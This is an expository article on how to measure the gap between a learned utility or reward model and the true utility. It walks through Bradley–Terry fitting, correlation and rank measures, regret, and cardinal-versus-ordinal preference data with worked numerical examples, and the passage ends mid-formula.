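# Measuring how closely a learned utility function matches the true one

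## Utility functions and the measures used to compare them

A utility function assigns a number to each option in a set, with higher numbers for options that are better by a particular person's standards. Preference learning estimates a utility function that would account for choices people have made, usually between two options at a time. This estimate is the learned utility. The true utility is the function that gives each option's worth to the person. There are several ways to measure how close the learned utility is to the true one, and they give different results.

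Much of the interest in the question comes from training AI systems. A reward function is a utility function that developers use to train a system, and a reward model is a learned reward function, usually a neural network. A policy is a rule for choosing actions; a language model is a policy that chooses responses to prompts. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure, in which developers fit a reward model to people's feedback and then train a policy on it. Developers can also leave the policy unchanged and use best-of-n sampling, drawing n responses and keeping the one that the reward model scores highest. With either method, errors in the learned utility function can affect the system's behavior.

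The whole comparison uses one example. Someone looking for a flat has a list of five, A to E, with true utilities of 10, 9, 2, 1 and 0. Two are good and three are poor, and the wide gap between B and C later causes the measures to give different results.

### Order, size and lotteries

At a minimum, a utility function contains ordinal information, meaning which of two options is better but not by how much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the conditions for this. The person must be able to compare any two options (completeness), and if they like one flat at least as well as a second, and the second at least as well as a third, they must like the first at least as well as the third (transitivity). If both conditions hold and the set of options is finite, some assignment of numbers reproduces the person's order. Any strictly increasing transformation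 of those numbers keeps the order, so the flats could just as well have utilities of 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1.

Ordinal numbers are not enough to choose between gambles. In the encyclopedia's example, one gamble offers even chances of prizes numbered 2 and 4, and the other offers even chances of prizes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But ordinal numbers only show the order of the prizes, so the top prize could equally be numbered 10. The averages would then be 3 and 5, and the second gamble would look better even though the preferences over prizes are the same.

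Choosing between gambles requires cardinal information, meaning how large the differences between options are relative to one another. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed using lotteries to get it. The worst flat, E, is set at 0 and the best, A, at 1. The flat-hunter then chooses between B for certain and a lottery that yields A with probability p and E otherwise, for different values of p. They have no preference between the two when p = 0.9, so B has a utility of 0.9. The same procedure puts C at 0.2 and D at 0.1. Multiplying these utilities by ten gives the original numbers.

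All this supposes that the person values a lottery at the average of its prizes, weighted by their chances. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem replaces that supposition with conditions on preferences. Besides completeness and transitivity there are two. Continuity requires that, for any three options in order of merit, some lottery between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. Independence requires that mixing the same chance of some third thing into two options does not change which of them is better. A person's preferences over lotteries meet all four conditions if and only if there is a function u such that the person ranks every lottery L by its expected utility,

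$$EU(L) = \sum_k p_k\, u(o_k),$$

where $p_k$ is the chance of outcome $o_k$. That function is unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means multiplying it by a positive number and adding a constant.

The step from C up to B is meaningfully seven times the step from B up to A, because every permitted change of scale preserves that ratio. "B is worth 9" and "A is worth 1 more than B" mean nothing by themselves, since those numbers depend on the scale. The theorem also provides no way to compare utilities between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, two people can have identical preferences over every lottery even though one is delighted by the best option and the other finds it merely the least bad.

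Real people break the independence condition in Maurice Allais's paradox. In one version, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. If u is their utility function, the first preference requires 0.34u(2400) to exceed 0.33u(2500) + 0.01u(0), and the second requires the reverse, so no method can find a utility function that fits both choices.

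Theorists have also long disagreed about whether lottery utilities measure how strongly a person prefers one sure thing to another. *Expected utility* (2002) cites Leonard Savage's warning against confusing von Neumann and Morgenstern's function with utility in riskless situations, and Kenneth Arrow's description of cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". The disagreement matters less for judging a learned utility when the system will face gambles, because it then needs lottery utilities. It matters more for the training data, because datasets for reward models mostly record choices between two responses, without lotteries. If a learned utility gets the sizes of utility differences right, the information about size must therefore have come from something other than lotteries.

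Information about the strength of preferences can come from comparing them, for example by asking whether someone's preference for A over C is stronger than their preference for C over E. Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet showed in 1955 that, under certain structural conditions, an ordering of utility differences fixes the utility function up to a positive linear transformation. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) builds on this result, but instead of asking people for that ordering, it uses signals such as response time, on the reasoning that people tend to answer faster when their preference is stronger. Usually, though, the information comes from noise in the choices themselves.

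### Fitting a utility function to choices

The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, which treats choice as partly random. The probability that a person chooses option i over option j is a logistic function of the difference in utility:

$$P(i \succ j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(u_i - u_j)}}.$$

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace the idea to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and the formal statement to Bradley and Terry in 1952. If two options have equal utilities, each is chosen half the time. With the flat-hunter's numbers, A beats B in 73% of choices, since their utilities differ by only 1, and C beats E in 88%.

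Fitting the model means finding the utilities under which the observed choices were most probable. In a reward model the options are responses y to a prompt x, and instead of a separate number for each option a network r computes the number from the prompt and the response, so it can also score responses that nobody has compared. Given N recorded choices, with $y^+$ the chosen response and $y^-$ the rejected one, training minimises

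$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log \sigma\big(r(x_k, y_k^+) - r(x_k, y_k^-)\big).$$

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 50 to every score changes no probability and no loss, and the data cannot rule out such a shift. If every comparison is between two responses to the same prompt, adding a different constant for each prompt cannot be detected either. Kaufmann and colleagues make the related point that a dataset which compares poems with poems and code with code, but never a poem with a program, gives no basis for comparing utilities across the two. In the flat example, if the person compared A only with B, and C, D and E only with one another, the choices would give no information about the gap between the good flats and the poor ones.

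Multiplying the utilities, however, changes the model's predictions. Doubling every flat's utility raises the predicted probability that A beats B from 73% to 88%. Bradley–Terry therefore fixes a scale, but the scale depends on how consistently the person chooses. Someone with the same tastes who chose more consistently would have a more spread-out learned utility function. That is one reason to want measures that don't change when the learned utility is multiplied by a positive constant.

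Noise also lets the model learn the size of utility differences. A single choice indicates only which option is better, but the frequency of choices over many repetitions shows by how much. Differences quickly become harder to estimate as they grow. With a difference of 7, as between B and C, the worse flat wins about once in 1,100 comparisons; with a difference of 8, as between A and C, it wins about once in 3,000. Distinguishing those two differences would take thousands of repeats of each comparison, and in practice there are often no repeats at all. Kaufmann and colleagues note that with one clear-cut answer per pair, the loss can in principle keep falling as the learned differences grow without limit. They note that the smoothness of the network mainly prevents this, because the network has to give similar scores to similar items.

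Utility differences inferred from noise in people's choices need not match those inferred from lotteries. If two flats are identical except that one costs slightly less, nearly everyone would choose the cheaper one every time. A Bradley–Terry fit would then give a large difference in utility, because the model can't distinguish an easy choice from an important one. But nobody would take much of a risk to get the cheaper flat, so lotteries would imply a small difference.

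Training still returns a function if the Bradley–Terry assumption is false. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that minimising the loss is equivalent to minimising the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard gap between probability distributions) between the actual choice probabilities and those the model can produce, with each pair weighted by how often the data compare it. The best fit recovers the actual probabilities when they have the Bradley–Terry form. Otherwise it is only the closest approximation, and which approximation is closest depends on the pairs in the data. Two teams could therefore study the same person, collect different pairs and learn different utilities, even from unlimited data.

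### What "true utility" takes for granted

Measuring how far a learned utility is from the true one assumes that a true one exists. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model: preferences are transitive, a single number for each option determines them, the probability of a choice depends only on the difference between two such numbers, and choices are independent across pairs and do not depend on who is answering. It adds that these assumptions often fail in practice.

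Cyclic preferences are the clearest example of a pattern that no set of scores can reproduce, as when someone tends to prefer rock to scissors, scissors to paper and paper to rock. Fang and colleagues describe the loss of detail by counting free parameters. The pairwise choice probabilities for n options can take n(n−1)/2 independent values, while a Bradley–Terry model has n−1 free parameters. For five flats, that is ten independent probabilities and four parameters.

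Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, question whether a single number can represent a person's preferences. In their model, a person has several priorities, each with its own ranking, and these priorities may not combine into a single utility. Their example is a choice between saving a thousand people and saving one's mother from a runaway trolley. A person forced to choose may answer almost arbitrarily, but the learner treats the answer as a noisy measurement of a definite utility. Other priorities can't be judged one case at a time. For example, someone may want an automated rule not to harm a protected group disproportionately, and whether one decision violates that priority depends on the rule's other decisions. Flanigan and Si show that some priorities of this kind cannot be detected from comparisons of single cases. They also show that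 Bradley–Terry is the special case of their model in which priorities always combine and can be judged one case at a time.

In a simulation from that work, when simulated people resolved their indecision in ways the learner did not expect, the results were much worse on some metrics but only modestly worse on others. The choice of measure therefore affects how serious the problem appears. Letting people report that they were undecided, instead of forcing them to choose, made learning considerably faster.

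A single reward model is usually trained on many people's choices, which raises a further problem because different people's utilities have no common scale. An investigator has to define the group's true utility. All the formulas below assume that a definite true utility u exists. If it doesn't, one can still test whether a learned function predicts choices, but its distance from the true utility is undefined.

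### The formulas

Write $u_i$ for the true utility of option i, $\hat u_i$ for the learned one, n for the number of options, and a bar for an average over them. The most obvious measure is the mean squared error,

$$\mathrm{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}(\hat u_i - u_i)^2,$$

and it is nearly useless here, because it penalises changes of scale that make no difference to any preference. Suppose a learned function gives the flats 20, 18, 4, 2 and 0, exactly double their true utilities. Every choice and every lottery comes out right, and the mean squared error is 37.2. A function that gives all five flats 4.4, and so can't tell the best from the worst, has an error of 17.8. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, make the objection in general form for the related straight-line distance: two reward functions can lie arbitrarily far apart and rank all policies alike, or arbitrarily close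 together and rank them in opposite orders.

Pearson correlation removes the scale before it compares:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)(\hat u_i - \bar{\hat u})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (u_i - \bar u)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat u_i - \bar{\hat u})^2}}.$$

Pearson correlation measures the strength of the linear relation between learned and true utilities, from −1 to 1. A positive affine transformation of either function leaves it unchanged, which is appropriate because utilities are only defined up to such a transformation. Its value depends on the set of options chosen for the comparison. It can also mislead when responses to different prompts are pooled. A reward model that ranks the responses to every prompt perfectly, but adds an arbitrary constant for each prompt, can show a poor correlation over the pooled responses.

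Rank agreement discards sizes altogether. Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier (2012), in *ECAI 2012 Tutorial on Preference Learning*, give the two common formulas, which for rankings without ties are

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}, \qquad \tau = 1 - \frac{4D}{n(n-1)}.$$

In Spearman's rho, $d_i$ is the difference between an option's true rank and its learned rank. In Kendall's tau, D is the number of pairs that the learned utility puts in the wrong order. Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs that it puts in the right order. Over all pairs and without ties, tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. When the true utility has only a few grades, many options tie, so pairwise accuracy is computed only over pairs from different grades. The tutorial calls this version the C-index. Applying a strictly increasing transformation to either function changes none of these measures.

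These measures also give every position equal weight. Swapping the two worst options counts as much as swapping the two best, which Fürnkranz and Hüllermeier call undesirable in many applications, such as search. One remedy is normalised discounted cumulative gain. It gives each of the n options a credit for its true rank, from n−1 for the best to 0 for the worst, and divides that credit by the logarithm of one plus the option's position in the learned ranking. It then adds up the results and divides the total by the total for a perfect ranking. This measure still uses only the order of the options, but mistakes near the top lower the score more.

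Kaufmann and colleagues wanted a measure that, unlike rank agreement, captures the size of utility differences and ignores order. Their Pearson distance correlation is the Pearson correlation between the absolute differences $|u_i - u_j|$ and $|\hat u_i - \hat u_j|$ over randomly drawn pairs. It is 0 when the learned differences have no linear relation to the true ones and 1 when they are proportional to them. It also does not change under positive affine transformations or a complete reversal, so a function that gives the five flats 0, 1, 8, 9 and 10, ranking the best flat last, still scores 1. This makes it unsuitable for use by itself, and they propose it only as a complement to ordinal measures.

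They also used it to test whether plain Bradley–Terry training learns sizes. In simulations with 50 comparisons per run, this training scored about 0.53 on average. The figure was the same in runs where the simulated person never made a mistake, even though those choices had no error frequencies to learn from. In those runs the sizes must have come from the smoothness of the network and the features of the items, which suggests that less of this learning comes from noise than the model's theory implies.

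Regret asks what the errors cost. For a set S of available options it is the true utility of the best one minus the true utility of the one that the learned function puts on top:

$$\mathrm{Regret}(S) = \max_{i \in S} u_i - u_{\hat\imath}, \qquad \hat\imath = \arg\max_{i \in S} \hat u_i.$$

For a policy that acts over many steps, regret compares the best policy with the one that does best on the learned reward, using expected total reward under the true reward function in place of $u$. When each option has a guaranteed outcome, any strictly increasing transformation of the learned utility leaves regret unchanged, because the same option still ranks highest. When the options are lotteries, only positive affine transformations are sure to do so. Adding a constant to the true utility doesn't change regret, but multiplying the true utility by ten multiplies regret by ten.

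Dividing one option's true utility by another's gives a figure without units, but that figure changes when a constant is added to every utility. If the best flat is worth 10, the chosen one 9 and the worst 0, the proportional loss is 10%. Adding 90 to every utility changes no preference, but it reduces the loss to 1%. Subtracting 10 instead makes the loss undefined, because the best flat is then worth 0. *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) replaced a ratio of this sort with a difference for the related reason that a ratio only makes sense if all rewards are positive. Dividing the difference by the range from the best option to the worst gives 10% on every scale.

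Regret is the closest of these measures to what people ultimately care about, but it has drawbacks. Finding the policy that a learned reward favours can take a great deal of computation, as Skalse and colleagues point out, and a bad result may be due to the optimiser rather than the reward. Regret also applies only to the scenarios tested. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) compares two measures for a robot's motion planner: how well the learned weights match the user's true ones, and how much reward the resulting motion earns. Only the second can show that imperfect weights still produce the best motion, but it holds only for the scenarios in which the planner was run.

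Every formula so far requires the true utility, which is known only in simulations. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends evaluating a reward model fitted to real people's comparisons by its pairwise accuracy on choices kept out of training, its calibration (whether predicted choice probabilities match observed frequencies) and the resulting system's behaviour. It also warns against reading the model's raw score as an absolute utility.

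### Where the measures part

Three learned utility functions, X, Y and W, make different errors on the five flats. X assigns utilities of 9, 10, 2, 1 and 0, which swaps the two good flats and gets the rest right. Y assigns 10, 9, 0, 1 and 2, which gets the good flats right but reverses the order of the poor ones. W assigns 10, 2, 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, which ranks all five flats correctly but gets the sizes of the utilities badly wrong.

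| Measure | X | Y | W | Changes to the learned utility that never matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | 0.4 | 1.6 | 10.5 | none |
| Pearson correlation | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.68 | positive affine |
| Pearson distance correlation | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.46 | positive affine, and reversal |
| Spearman's rho | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 | any increasing |
| Kendall's tau | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | any increasing |
| Pairwise accuracy | 90% | 70% | 100% | any increasing |
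| Discounted cumulative gain, normalised | 0.95 | 0.97 | 1 | any increasing |
| Regret, all five flats on offer | 1 | 0 | 0 | any increasing (sure options) |

X scores better than Y on both correlations and all the unweighted rank measures. The gap is wide on tau, because X has one pair out of order and Y has three. But a flat-hunter who acts on X takes B, for a regret of 1, while one who acts on Y takes A, for a regret of 0. Y's errors are all among flats that nobody with this list would rent. Y also scores slightly better on the discounted measure, which puts extra weight on the top of the ranking.

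That verdict depends on which flats are available. Suppose A and B are already taken. A flat-hunter who acts on X takes C, the best of the three left, while one who acts on Y takes E and loses 2. Y's correlation with the truth is −1 among those three flats. The correlation of 0.96 across all five does not reveal this, because nearly all the variation it reflects comes from the gap between the good flats and the poor ones.

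One can also average the loss over the possible lists. If two of the five flats, drawn at random, are on offer, X loses 0.1 on average and Y loses 0.4. With three on offer, X loses 0.3 and Y loses 0.2, so Y now does better. With four, X loses 0.6 and Y loses nothing. A longer list is more likely to include a good flat, and when it does, Y's mistakes stop mattering and X's matter more. Pairwise accuracy is based on lists of two, which helps explain why X scores higher on it.

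W scores perfectly on every measure of rank, so it causes no regret when all the options are certain, but its Pearson correlation is far lower than that of X or Y. That low score is deserved only if the flat-hunter will have to gamble. Suppose B is available today, and turning it down means an even chance of A or E next week. By the true utilities, B is worth 9 and the gamble is worth 5, so the flat-hunter should take B. By W, B is worth only 2 and the gamble is worth 5.85. Someone acting on W would therefore turn B down and lose 4 units of true utility on average. X and Y both lead to the right decision here, even though they rank some flats wrongly.

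The gamble is worth taking only if the chance of A is above 90%, but W recommends it from about 4% upwards, so W gives the wrong advice anywhere between those two figures, not just at an even chance. Just above the lower limit, the flat-hunter would be giving up a flat worth 9 for a lottery worth less than 0.4. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves more generally that purely ordinal data can fail to determine which of two policies is better.

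## When a correct ranking is enough and when the size of differences matters

The learned function W ranked all five flats correctly but still gave bad advice about a gamble. People who train reward models need to know how often they face the same problem, because their data mostly record which of two responses someone preferred, and the measure they usually report, pairwise accuracy, depends only on rank. Preference data and pairwise accuracy are fine if they only need the right order.

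### The case for order alone

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that order is enough. Developers use a reward model to find good responses, so it does not matter whether the model also gives the right probability that a person would choose one response over another. All they require is "order consistency". For any two prompt-response pairs $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$, the learned reward $\hat r$ must agree with the true reward $r$ about which is better:

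$$\big(\hat r(x_1,y_1) - \hat r(x_2,y_2)\big)\big(r(x_1,y_1) - r(x_2,y_2)\big) > 0.$$

This holds when the learned reward is a strictly increasing transformation of the true one. Best-of-n sampling then has zero regret, as W did when every flat was a certain outcome. The same is true of a contextual bandit, a system that observes a situation, takes one action and receives one reward.

Training a model to rank responses correctly is also easier than training it to predict accurate probabilities. Sun and colleagues propose replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with an ordinary classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether it won its comparison. The classifier's score then serves as the reward. The labels contain mistakes, so the true order is never directly visible. However, Sun and colleagues prove that a model that agrees with nearly all the labels will also agree with most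 of the true order, provided that people rarely err on most pairs and err less as the gap in reward grows.

### Trade-offs between prompts

Best-of-n sampling treats each prompt separately, so choosing a better answer to one doesn't worsen the answer to another. When developers train a policy, one network answers every prompt, and they usually keep it close to the model they started from, so improving some answers can make others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, by Parker Whitfill and Stewy Slocum, gives an example from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the policy on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 validation examples through one run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the examples finished with a higher loss than they started with.

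Comparing answers to the same prompt doesn't show whether an improvement on one prompt is worth more than an improvement on another, so someone has to decide that separately. Suppose two models answer three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous error in a medical answer, while model B gives slightly better-written answers to the other two prompts. B wins two of the three comparisons. But if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6 in total.

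Their theorem generalises this to any method that uses only ordinal comparisons between responses to the same prompt. No such method can return the most preferred model for every possible preference and every set of feasible models. The proof needs only two models and two prompts, with A better on the medical prompt and B better on a prompt about style. Two developers may agree about which response to each prompt is better, but one cares mainly about medicine and prefers A, while the other cares mainly about style and prefers B. A training method receives the same data from both, so it must return the same model to both, and one of them gets the wrong model. More comparisons would not help, because the two developers would agree on those as well.

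Sun and colleagues' order consistency condition doesn't solve this, even though it also covers responses to different prompts. Suppose A's medical answer is worth 100, B's two better-written answers are worth 0.2 each, and the other three answers are worth 0. A learned reward that replaces these values with 3, 2 and 0 puts all six answers in the right order, including across prompts. But it gives A a total of 3 and B a total of 4, when their true totals are 100 and 0.4, so it ranks the wrong model higher despite ranking the best response to every prompt first.

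The theorem is about the worst case, so it does not imply that ordinal training usually fails, and one of Whitfill and Slocum's experiments suggests that it often succeeds. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, which made it practical to ask labelers which whole model they preferred. DPO favoured a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the other in 83% of 401 cases. A cardinal version, which also used the size of each improvement, did so in 90%. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 33% for DPO and 92% for the cardinal version. The gap may overstate the cardinal version's advantage, since they chose this design after it had looked promising in a pilot.

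### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem covers choices between single responses to one prompt. Other choices contain cardinal information, even though each answer only names the preferred option. Suppose a developer can have either the medical fix or some number of small improvements in style. If they stop preferring the fix at 500 improvements, the fix is worth about 500 times as much as one improvement. This works for the same reason as the lottery procedure for the flats. A model that will face an unknown prompt is a kind of lottery, so a choice between two models is a choice between two lotteries.

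Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that error-free choices between individual trajectories (sequences of states and actions) reveal only their order. This order is not enough to find the best policy when the environment involves chance. They also prove that choices between lotteries over trajectories determine each trajectory's total reward up to a positive affine transformation.

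The lotteries have to span prompts. Choices between lotteries over responses to a single prompt show how large the differences are within that prompt, but not how they compare with differences on other prompts. The two developers in the proof could agree about every such lottery and still prefer different models. Choices between whole models avoid this problem, but Whitfill and Slocum think a labeler might need weeks to decide between two commercial chatbots.

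The theorem also assumes one fixed answer per comparison, so it does not apply to the choice frequencies that Bradley–Terry relies on. Skalse and colleagues point out that, oddly, a person who makes mistakes can therefore reveal more than a person who makes none. They warn that this depends on the precise form of the noise and would not hold for many other kinds.

Without any assumption about noise, frequencies do not even determine which option is better. *AnyRank* (2026), which is about ranking robot policies and similar systems from trials, gives an example. One policy scores 1 in 70% of trials and 0 otherwise. Another averages 0.85 with little variation. The first policy wins about 70% of their contests but has the lower average, 0.7, because it wins by about 0.15 and loses by about 0.85. When a third policy that scores 1 in 30% of trials is added, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the first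 policy highest, and more data only reduces the uncertainty around this wrong order.

A person whose tastes fluctuate can produce the same pattern. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, show that someone may choose x over y more than half the time even though y has the higher average utility, if the occasional preferences for y are strong enough. Choices alone cannot rule this out, because nobody observes the noise separately from the utility. Response times can help. Rare but strong preferences for y should appear as unusually quick choices of y. Let p be the share of choices that go to x, and let $F_x(t)$ and $F_y(t)$ be the shares of x-choices and y-choices that the person makes within time t. If

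$$F_y(t) \le \frac{p}{1-p}\,F_x(t) \quad \text{for every } t,$$

then y cannot have the higher utility, whatever the shape of the noise. With p at 70%, the share of y-choices made within any given time may be up to 7/3 times the share of x-choices made by then. The result does assume that larger differences produce faster decisions.

Whitfill and Slocum object that choice frequencies measure how obvious a difference is, not how important it is. Nearly everyone would reject both an obvious spelling error and dangerous medical misinformation, so a Bradley–Terry fit treats correcting either one as the same size of improvement. Repeating the comparisons wouldn't help, which makes this a stronger objection than the usual complaint that datasets contain only one comparison per pair.

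### Asking what an improvement is worth

One alternative is to ask labelers directly how much better one response is than another. For more than 25,000 pairs of responses, five labelers stated the most they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one. They reported that this took 6–10% longer than only choosing the better response. One pair of answers to a question about common data structures received a high figure, 6.34. The better response listed several structures, and the worse one consisted only of the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". Another pair received 0.13 because both responsesoffered accurate explanations of the term "nuclear family", one somewhat fuller.

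Training then fits differences in reward to the stated payments. If $w_i$ is the payment for moving from response $y_i$ to response $y_i'$, the learned reward minimises

$$\sum_i \big(\hat r(x_i, y_i') - \hat r(x_i, y_i) - w_i\big)^2.$$

Whitfill and Slocum prove that, given labels for every pair of responses to every prompt, the feasible model with the highest average learned reward is the one the developer most prefers. The proof assumes that utility is proportional to money, so $5 is worth five times as much as $1.

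On held-out pairs, the cardinal method predicted payments with 56% lower squared error than ordinal training. Some advantage was expected, because only the cardinal method had trained on payments. The result still shows that the payments contain a consistent signal that ordinal training had not recovered, though it can't show that payments are the right measure of importance. Unweighted accuracy on held-out choices was almost the same, at 51.6% for the cardinal method and 51.1% for DPO. Weighting each choice by its stated payment raised these figures to 56.7% and 52.8%, so unweighted accuracy alone would have missed nearly all of the difference.

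They also argue that the payments contradict the Bradley–Terry model, because the distribution of payments has a sharper peak and thinner tails than a logistic curve. This is weak evidence, because the model assumes a logistic curve only for the noise in choices between two given options. It makes no assumption about how large the differences are across a dataset, which depends on which pairs the dataset includes.

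The labels have other limits. Nobody actually paid, although Whitfill and Slocum cite earlier findings that hypothetical and real payments are usually similar. Only one labeler priced each training pair, and on a small separate set the labelers agreed with one another about 67% of the time. Some labels were given in multiples of a reference improvement instead of money. Each labeler's figures were divided by their standard deviation to put everyone on the same scale. This would change nothing with one labeler, but with five it determines how much each one counts, because someone who cares little about any of the responses gets the same spread as someone who cares a great deal.

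Graded ratings also provide information about the size of differences. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a single network on both ordinary comparisons and numerical ratings of qualities such as helpfulness and correctness. On prompts unlike those in the training data, it was more robust than a model trained on comparisons alone, both in best-of-n sampling and when used to train a policy. The ratings also added judgments about several separate qualities, so the improvement may not have come from information about size.

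### When some comparisons are noisier than others

Bradley–Terry also assumes that every comparison is equally noisy. If that is false, the fitted model can get even the order wrong. Part of the variation in noise is between people, and some models allow for this. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes one in which annotator a has a reliability $\gamma_a$, and the chance that they choose i over j is $\sigma(\gamma_a(u_i - u_j))$. This gives less weight to inconsistent annotators, but it does not help when the same person finds some comparisons harder than others for reasons unrelated to the difference in utility.

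Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies that case. A comparison can be hard because the two responses are about equally good. It can also be hard because the difference, though large, is difficult to notice, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle but serious error. People split about evenly in both cases, and Bradley–Terry treats both as small differences in utility. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing i over j (the logarithm of the chance of choosing i divided by the chance of choosing j) are

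$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \beta_{ij}(u_i - u_j).$$

Here $\beta_{ij}$ measures how much of the difference people notice, and $\eta_{ij}$ covers habits such as favouring the response on the left. Bradley–Terry is the case where $\beta_{ij} = 1$ and $\eta_{ij} = 0$ for every pair.

Xing gives an example with three options, A, B and C, whose true utilities are 2, 1 and 0. People have no habit of favouring either side, but they notice the difference between B and C much more readily than the other differences. For some small number e, the log-odds are e for A over B, e for A over C and 5e for B over C. The majority prefers the better option in every pair, yet no set of scores can reproduce these log-odds, because the log-odds of A over C would have to be the sum of the other two, which is 6e.

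A Bradley–Terry fit has to compromise. When choices are close to even and each pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting score for each option is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of options:

$$\hat u_A = \frac{e + e}{3} = \frac{2e}{3}, \qquad \hat u_B = \frac{-e + 5e}{3} = \frac{4e}{3}, \qquad \hat u_C = \frac{-e - 5e}{3} = -2e.$$

Adding 2e to each fitted value gives 0 for C, 8e/3 for A and 10e/3 for B. The fit ranks B above A, even though A is better and most people who compare the two choose A. Someone who uses the fit to choose among all three options takes B and has a regret of 1.

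The error can also occur when e is larger. Xing reports the same reversal at e = 0.4, where A beats each of B and C 60% of the time and B beats C 88% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley–Terry ranks options by their overall share of wins. B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so B ranks first because it beats C so often.

In principle, a method that looked for the ranking that agrees with the most individual choices, instead of fitting probabilities, would find the right order here. The true order, A then B then C, agrees with 69% of the choices, while the fitted order agrees with only 63%. But Sun and colleagues' classifier would make the same mistake as Bradley–Terry if it learned the chance that each response wins, since B wins more often than A. And no method that aims for order would fix the *AnyRank* example, where the majority favours the worse policy.

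A more flexible model can't recover the sizes from the same data either. Xing proves that if $\eta_{ij}$ can vary from pair to pair, any utilities can fit the observed frequencies. Even with $\eta_{ij}$ fixed at zero, any utilities that agree with the majority on each pair will fit, because we can set $\beta_{ij} = \ell_{ij}/(u_i - u_j)$. If we don't know how noise varies between comparisons, the frequencies contain no more information about the utilities than the majority choices do, so the theorem about ordinal data applies again.

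It is less clear how unequal the noise is in practice. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference each time, and some participants were about six times as sensitive to it as others. Mean response times fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest difference, which supports using response time to measure the size of a difference. However, judging angles differs from judging responses, so these results may not carry over.

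For language models, Xing used 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The votes did not fit any single set of scores. Cycles accounted for 4.2% of the weighted variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a Bradley–Terry model was true (p = 0.008). This evidence weakened when ties counted as half a win for each side, and the votes combine many voters and prompts, which can create cycles even if each voter is consistent. Using single scores lost only 0.0034 bits per comparison, and there is no sign that the misfit is large enough to reverse the ranking of the models.

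### A free constant for every prompt

Comparisons within a prompt cannot detect a constant added to all of that prompt's scores, but such constants can greatly change a correlation pooled over prompts. Take two prompts with two responses each. The true utilities are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (1, 0) for the second. The learned ones are (1, 0) and (11, 10). Within each prompt the correlation is 1. Over all four responses, the mean true utility is 0.5 and the mean learned utility is 5.5, so

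$$r = \frac{(0.5)(-4.5) + (-0.5)(-5.5) + (0.5)(5.5) + (-0.5)(4.5)}{\sqrt{1}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{101}} \approx 0.1.$$

Pooled correlation can also be high when the learned function ranks the responses to every prompt incorrectly. Suppose there are two prompts with two responses each, and the true utilities are (1, 0) for the first prompt and (11, 10) for the second. If the learned utilities are (0, 1) and (10, 11), the learned function prefers the worse response to both prompts, but the correlation across all four responses is 0.98.

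*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) reports a milder version of this. A language model judge scored responses to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores over all responses, but only 0.27 after subtracting each prompt's average. When it chose among four responses, it achieved 21% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

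Most of the pooled correlation came from agreement about which prompts had good responses in general. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. Given those figures, agreement within prompts contributes only about 0.06 of the 0.47 correlation. The judge also used only about 20 distinct scores, so it often gave two responses to the same prompt the same score. In a separate test, Landesberg asked the judge directly which of two responses was better, and the share of the possible improvement rose from 21% to 61%.

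Whether the constants matter depends on the use. They make no difference to choosing the best response to a prompt. They also make no difference to choosing between models, since every model answers every prompt and each one's total goes up by the same amount. Whitfill and Slocum prove that two reward functions represent the same preferences over models exactly when

$$r_1(x, y) = a\,r_2(x, y) + b(x)$$

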